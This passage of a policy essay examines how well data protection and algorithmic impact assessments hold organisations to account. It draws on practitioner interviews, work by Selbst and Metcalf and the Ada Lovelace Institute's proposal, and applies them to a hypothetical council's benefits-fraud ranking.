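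They described the usual steps, from deciding whether a project needed a full DPIA to choosing safeguards, but practice varied widely. Fourteen used a method that they or their organisation had devised. Of the 24 who discussed how thorough the work was, half used or had seen a lightweight version, which some compared to box-ticking.

Five participants said that DPIAs mostly start as an afterthought, and one of them added that this makes a project "more difficult to change". If the council's team started its DPIA after the vendor had installed the ranking, it could still record the risk to rent payments, but removing the count of changes of circumstances would mean renegotiating the contract.

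The five participants who had carried out an FRIA had little to guide them. Two named a method, in both cases the Dutch FRAIA. One of them complained that "there is no accepted methodology", and another participant thought risks to human rights were even harder to measure than risks to data protection. A third worried that a privacy team assessing fundamental rights would be "invading some other team's scope". They spoke more than a year before the European Commission released its draft template.

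The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and did not check participants' accounts against real assessments. They also interviewed no one as a person affected by a system, so the study shows how assessments look to the people involved in them.

### Control over the scope

The interviews largely support the claim that teams control the scope. One participant usually saw a single businessperson fill in the form, with occasional help from other departments. Another warned that people can avoid a full DPIA by wrongly answering no to a broad question such as "does the project use personal data?" Asking specifically about names or biometric data makes this harder. Of the 21 participants who discussed involving the people whose data an organisation uses, 11 said it rarely or never happened.

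The team also decides what to measure. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue that whoever chooses the measurable stand-in for a harm decides which harms count. An environmental assessor might measure pollutants in a river but not the illnesses of people who drink from it. The people harmed most also tend to have the least say in what is measured.

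Suppose the council's finance department defines the impact of a wrongful suspension as "payment not corrected within 30 days". A family that waits 29 days for its rent money would then count as unaffected, and the assessment could truthfully report a low figure.

Hiring an outside firm doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In 2018, Facebook worked with a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility, on a human rights assessment of its role in Myanmar, from which about 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh. The assessment identified effects on rights such as security and privacy. But according to Metcalf and colleagues, it did not mention the refugee crisis, and it mentioned genocide only twice, both times in connection with how Facebook had helped or could help.

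Legislators can limit the team's control over an assessment by fixing its questions, as they did in Article 27 of the EU AI Act. But fixed questions can miss serious problems. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the law professor Andrew Selbst (2021) cites a satirical paper about an algorithm that chooses which elderly people to turn into food. The algorithm passes checks for fairness, accountability and transparency because none of them covers whether people should be turned into food at all. Selbst prefers open questions that make developers explain their choices, although a team can evade these more easily.

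### The team's interest in going ahead

Twenty-three of the 26 participants described organisational or cultural obstacles, including small budgets, resistance to starting an assessment, and a focus on risks to the organisation rather than to the people whose data it uses.

Organisations can also weaken a legal duty without openly breaking it. Metcalf and colleagues use the term "legal endogeneity" for organisations working out the meaning of a law for themselves. If every vendor of benefits software produces a two-page assessment, that length becomes normal, and a council that asks for twenty pages seems unreasonable.

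But a team that wants to launch a system also wants to avoid a public failure. Selbst describes research on American trucking, where companies with large fleets and well-known names were more likely to go beyond what environmental law required. A vendor that sells only to councils has less of this incentive, because few claimants will know its name.

People within an organisation also want different things. One interviewee blocks an activity if the risks are too high, and another would stop a project if its overall risk was high. Selbst cites evidence that work on fairness in AI companies often depends on a few committed employees. The council's team might therefore produce an honest assessment, but this could depend on who is in the team that year.

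### Access to the result

DPIAs often stay private. Of the 21 interviewees who discussed sharing DPIAs outside the organisation, ten said the documents were not published and five said they were. One participant's clients did not share them even internally, so the finished document was forgotten.

Governments can require more openness, as Canada does with its published assessments. New York City also requires employers to post their bias audits, but researchers found few of these audits.

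### Whether assessments change projects

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not necessarily follow. Nobody seems to have counted how many projects have been stopped by an assessment. The Karlstad researchers' interview guide included a question about whether an assessment had led to changes in the system, but their paper does not report how many participants said yes.

Twelve interview participants had no explicit criteria for deciding whether a finished DPIA was good enough. Of the eleven who discussed checking that the organisation had put the safeguards in place, six followed up, but four had little or no view of what happened or took no part in it. One organisation let projects proceed while it was still working on the safeguards.

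Public records are a poor guide to how often assessments stop or change a project, because a team that drops a plan after an early workshop is unlikely to publish its assessment. Suppose 100 teams start an assessment. Ten abandon their projects, 30 change the design and 60 carry on as before. A public register would show 90 approvals and no refusals, and readers could not tell which 30 teams had changed their designs unless the teams also published their early drafts.

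Weak assessments can also contribute to change. Facebook removed accounts linked to Myanmar's military, including the commander-in-chief's, and Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to public pressure and the assessment. It is hard to know how much the assessment contributed. In Amsterdam, the welfare model was dropped because of poor results in a live pilot, after the city's assessments had failed to stop it.

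### Selbst's case for imperfect assessments

Selbst accepts much of the criticism but judges assessments by two goals. One is to make developers "think methodically about the details and potential impacts" of a project before changes become expensive. He expects this to work only in organisations with a sense of social obligation, because those that merely want to comply can complete an assessment without thinking seriously about impacts.

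The other goal is to record what developers decided and why, so that regulators and the public can learn from it. Selbst thinks this can succeed even if many companies comply badly. Suppose 30 councils use similar rankings, and 10 honestly record that counting changes of circumstances singles out people with fluctuating illnesses. A regulator could then warn the other 20.

He also hopes standards will rise over time, since companies tend to copy the leaders in their industry. But they can just as easily copy each other's ways of doing the minimum, and he admits it is hard to tell how often companies do more than the law requires.

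Selbst's argument has limits for the council's project. He writes about private companies and deliberately leaves public bodies aside. Better policy in three years' time would not help a claimant who misses her rent this month. The record is also useful only if it reaches someone who can learn from it, so a DPIA that nobody outside the organisation reads achieves neither of his goals. Selbst suggests that regulators could collect assessments and publish the lessons without releasing each document.

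### A committee that can refuse

Metcalf and colleagues argue that an assessment holds nobody to account unless it goes to a body with the power to demand changes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) describes how such a body could work. The Institute designed the process for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned collection of medical images on which companies and researchers could train and test AI. Applicants would go through seven steps:

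1. The applicant's team describes the system's purpose, who may be affected, what could go wrong and how to reduce the harm.
2. The platform's data access committee decides which applications go further.
3. Participants in a workshop, including patients, question the team's account and may identify other harms.
4. The team adds the findings to its assessment.
5. The committee weighs the risks and safeguards, and grants or refuses access to the images.
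6. The completed assessment goes on a public website.
7. The team revises it regularly, and after major changes to the model.

The team still describes its own system, but it no longer has the final say on which harms matter or whether the project proceeds. The committee's power comes from controlling something the applicant needs, so a company that can get its images elsewhere doesn't need the committee's permission.

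The NHS in England announced a trial in February 2022, but no completed assessment or committee decision seems to have been published since. Because publication was one of the steps, the process probably never ran in full. It remains a well-developed proposal, and there is no evidence of how often a committee would refuse.

The council could adopt the central idea by giving a small committee control of its old investigation files. The members could be, perhaps, a benefits adviser, a disabled claimant and a statistician from another council. The data team would need the committee to approve the DPIA for the experiment before copying the files.

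Outsiders can sometimes influence a product without any formal power. Metcalf and colleagues describe how the researcher Joy Buolamwini tested commercial facial recognition systems and found that they were least accurate for women with darker skin. In a follow-up, she and Inioluwa Deborah Raji found significantly less bias in the products from the first study than in comparable products it had not covered. This worked because the systems were publicly available. Nobody could test the council's ranking in the same way, because submitting invented benefit claims would be fraud.

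Outside reviewers also make mistakes, and some have reasons to be lenient. A consulting firm approved Amsterdam's welfare model before it failed. Selbst warns that professional assessors may depend on future work from the companies they assess. The council should therefore have someone other than the vendor choose and pay the reviewer.

### Publication and the UK's transparency records

Publication does not require a new committee. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a common form on which public bodies explain what a tool does, what data it uses, how staff use its output, and which impact assessments they have done. In February 2024, the government made it compulsory for central departments but not for councils.

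Departments were slow to start publishing records, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 in January 2025. The total has grown since, and GOV.UK lists the current records. But nobody can judge from the total how well departments comply without also knowing how many tools they use.

The Department for Work and Pensions left important details out of the record for its benefit advances model. Vendors may do the same, and one of the Karlstad interviewees said that their privacy assessments are often intentionally vague. Selbst fears that compulsory publication would encourage companies to be even vaguer, to protect themselves from competitors and critics. The council could reduce this problem by using its contract to require the full assessment from the vendor, then publishing a version with only genuine trade secrets removed.

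Even a detailed document may not help the people it concerns. Canada published both its assessment of the visa sorting system and the expert review, yet Das and colleagues found applicants on Reddit comparing their cases to work out how officers made decisions. The posts don't show how many had seen the documents, but an applicant can't learn from a general description of a model why her parents are still waiting. An advice charity could use the council's published assessment to challenge the whole ranking, but a claimant would also need a letter about her own case.

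### Courts and regulators

Courts can examine whether a public body's assessment was adequate, as the Court of Appeal did in *Bridges*, but only if someone brings a case, and by then the system may have been in use for years.

Judges may also review only whether the assessment followed the required procedure. Selbst explains that the US Supreme Court limited review of environmental assessments in this way, reasoning that judges who reviewed the substance would be replacing the agency's judgement with their own. An agency could therefore win in court if it described a harmful project thoroughly.

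He recommends writing some concrete minimum standards into the law. For example, if a statute required councils to speak to claimants before suspending their rent payments, a judge could check the files without deciding whether the ranking was good policy. The drawback is that organisations may do no more than the minimum.

Regulators can act without waiting for a claimant to sue, but they have limited staff. Seven of the 26 interviewees described weak enforcement by data protection authorities, including a lack of follow-up on DPIAs. One wanted a firm deadline for replies when an organisation consults the regulator about a high risk. The GDPR already sets a limit of up to 14 weeks, but the regulator can pause this period while it waits for information. Because regulators oversee the interviewees' work, these views are weak evidence of how often regulators act.

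### The case for leaving it to the team

Defenders of self-assessment argue that only the people who build a system know it well enough to assess it. Selbst describes a study of a company that found customers for car dealers. Its data scientists wanted to keep more dealers as clients. They redefined that goal as sending dealers better customers, and then as sending customers who could get a loan. Because of gaps in the data, they ended up predicting whether a person's credit score was above or below 500. The researchers could trace these decisions because they drew on six months of fieldwork with the team. A reviewer who saw only the finished model would probably have missed most of them.

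Defenders also point out that outside review takes time and money. If it delayed the council's ranking by six months, the council would lose about £200,000 of the £400,000 a year it hopes to recover. However, under the original plan the ranking would have led to about 164 wrongful suspensions a year, so the delay would spare about 82 claimants.

Councils that buy the same product could share the cost. One Karlstad interviewee carries out "umbrella" DPIAs, which examine a cloud service's common risks before any particular organisation uses it. The interviewee has also used institutional bargaining power to obtain audit rights. If 30 councils commissioned a £30,000 review of one vendor's ranking, each would pay £1,000. Together, they would also be harder for the vendor to ignore. Each council would still have to assess how its own investigators use the scores.

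The project team's expertise is a good reason for it to write the description of the system, but a much weaker reason for it to choose which harms count or approve its own work. The data team may not know how the ranking affects an investigator's day or what happens to a claimant when the rent is late, while the investigator and the claimant do. Metcalf and colleagues agree that self-assessment is better than no assessment, but they object to relying on it alone.

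No council could afford an outside review of every chatbot and spreadsheet, so someone has to choose which projects get one. If the choice depends on a team's own risk rating, the team can avoid review by rating its project as low-risk. The Canadian questionnaire has this weakness. A council could instead send a reviewer every system that affects benefits, housing or care, plus a random tenth of the projects that teams have rated as low-risk. A department that understated the risks of five projects would then have about a 41% chance of having at least one reviewed. That risk would deter the department only if the reviewer could delay the launch.
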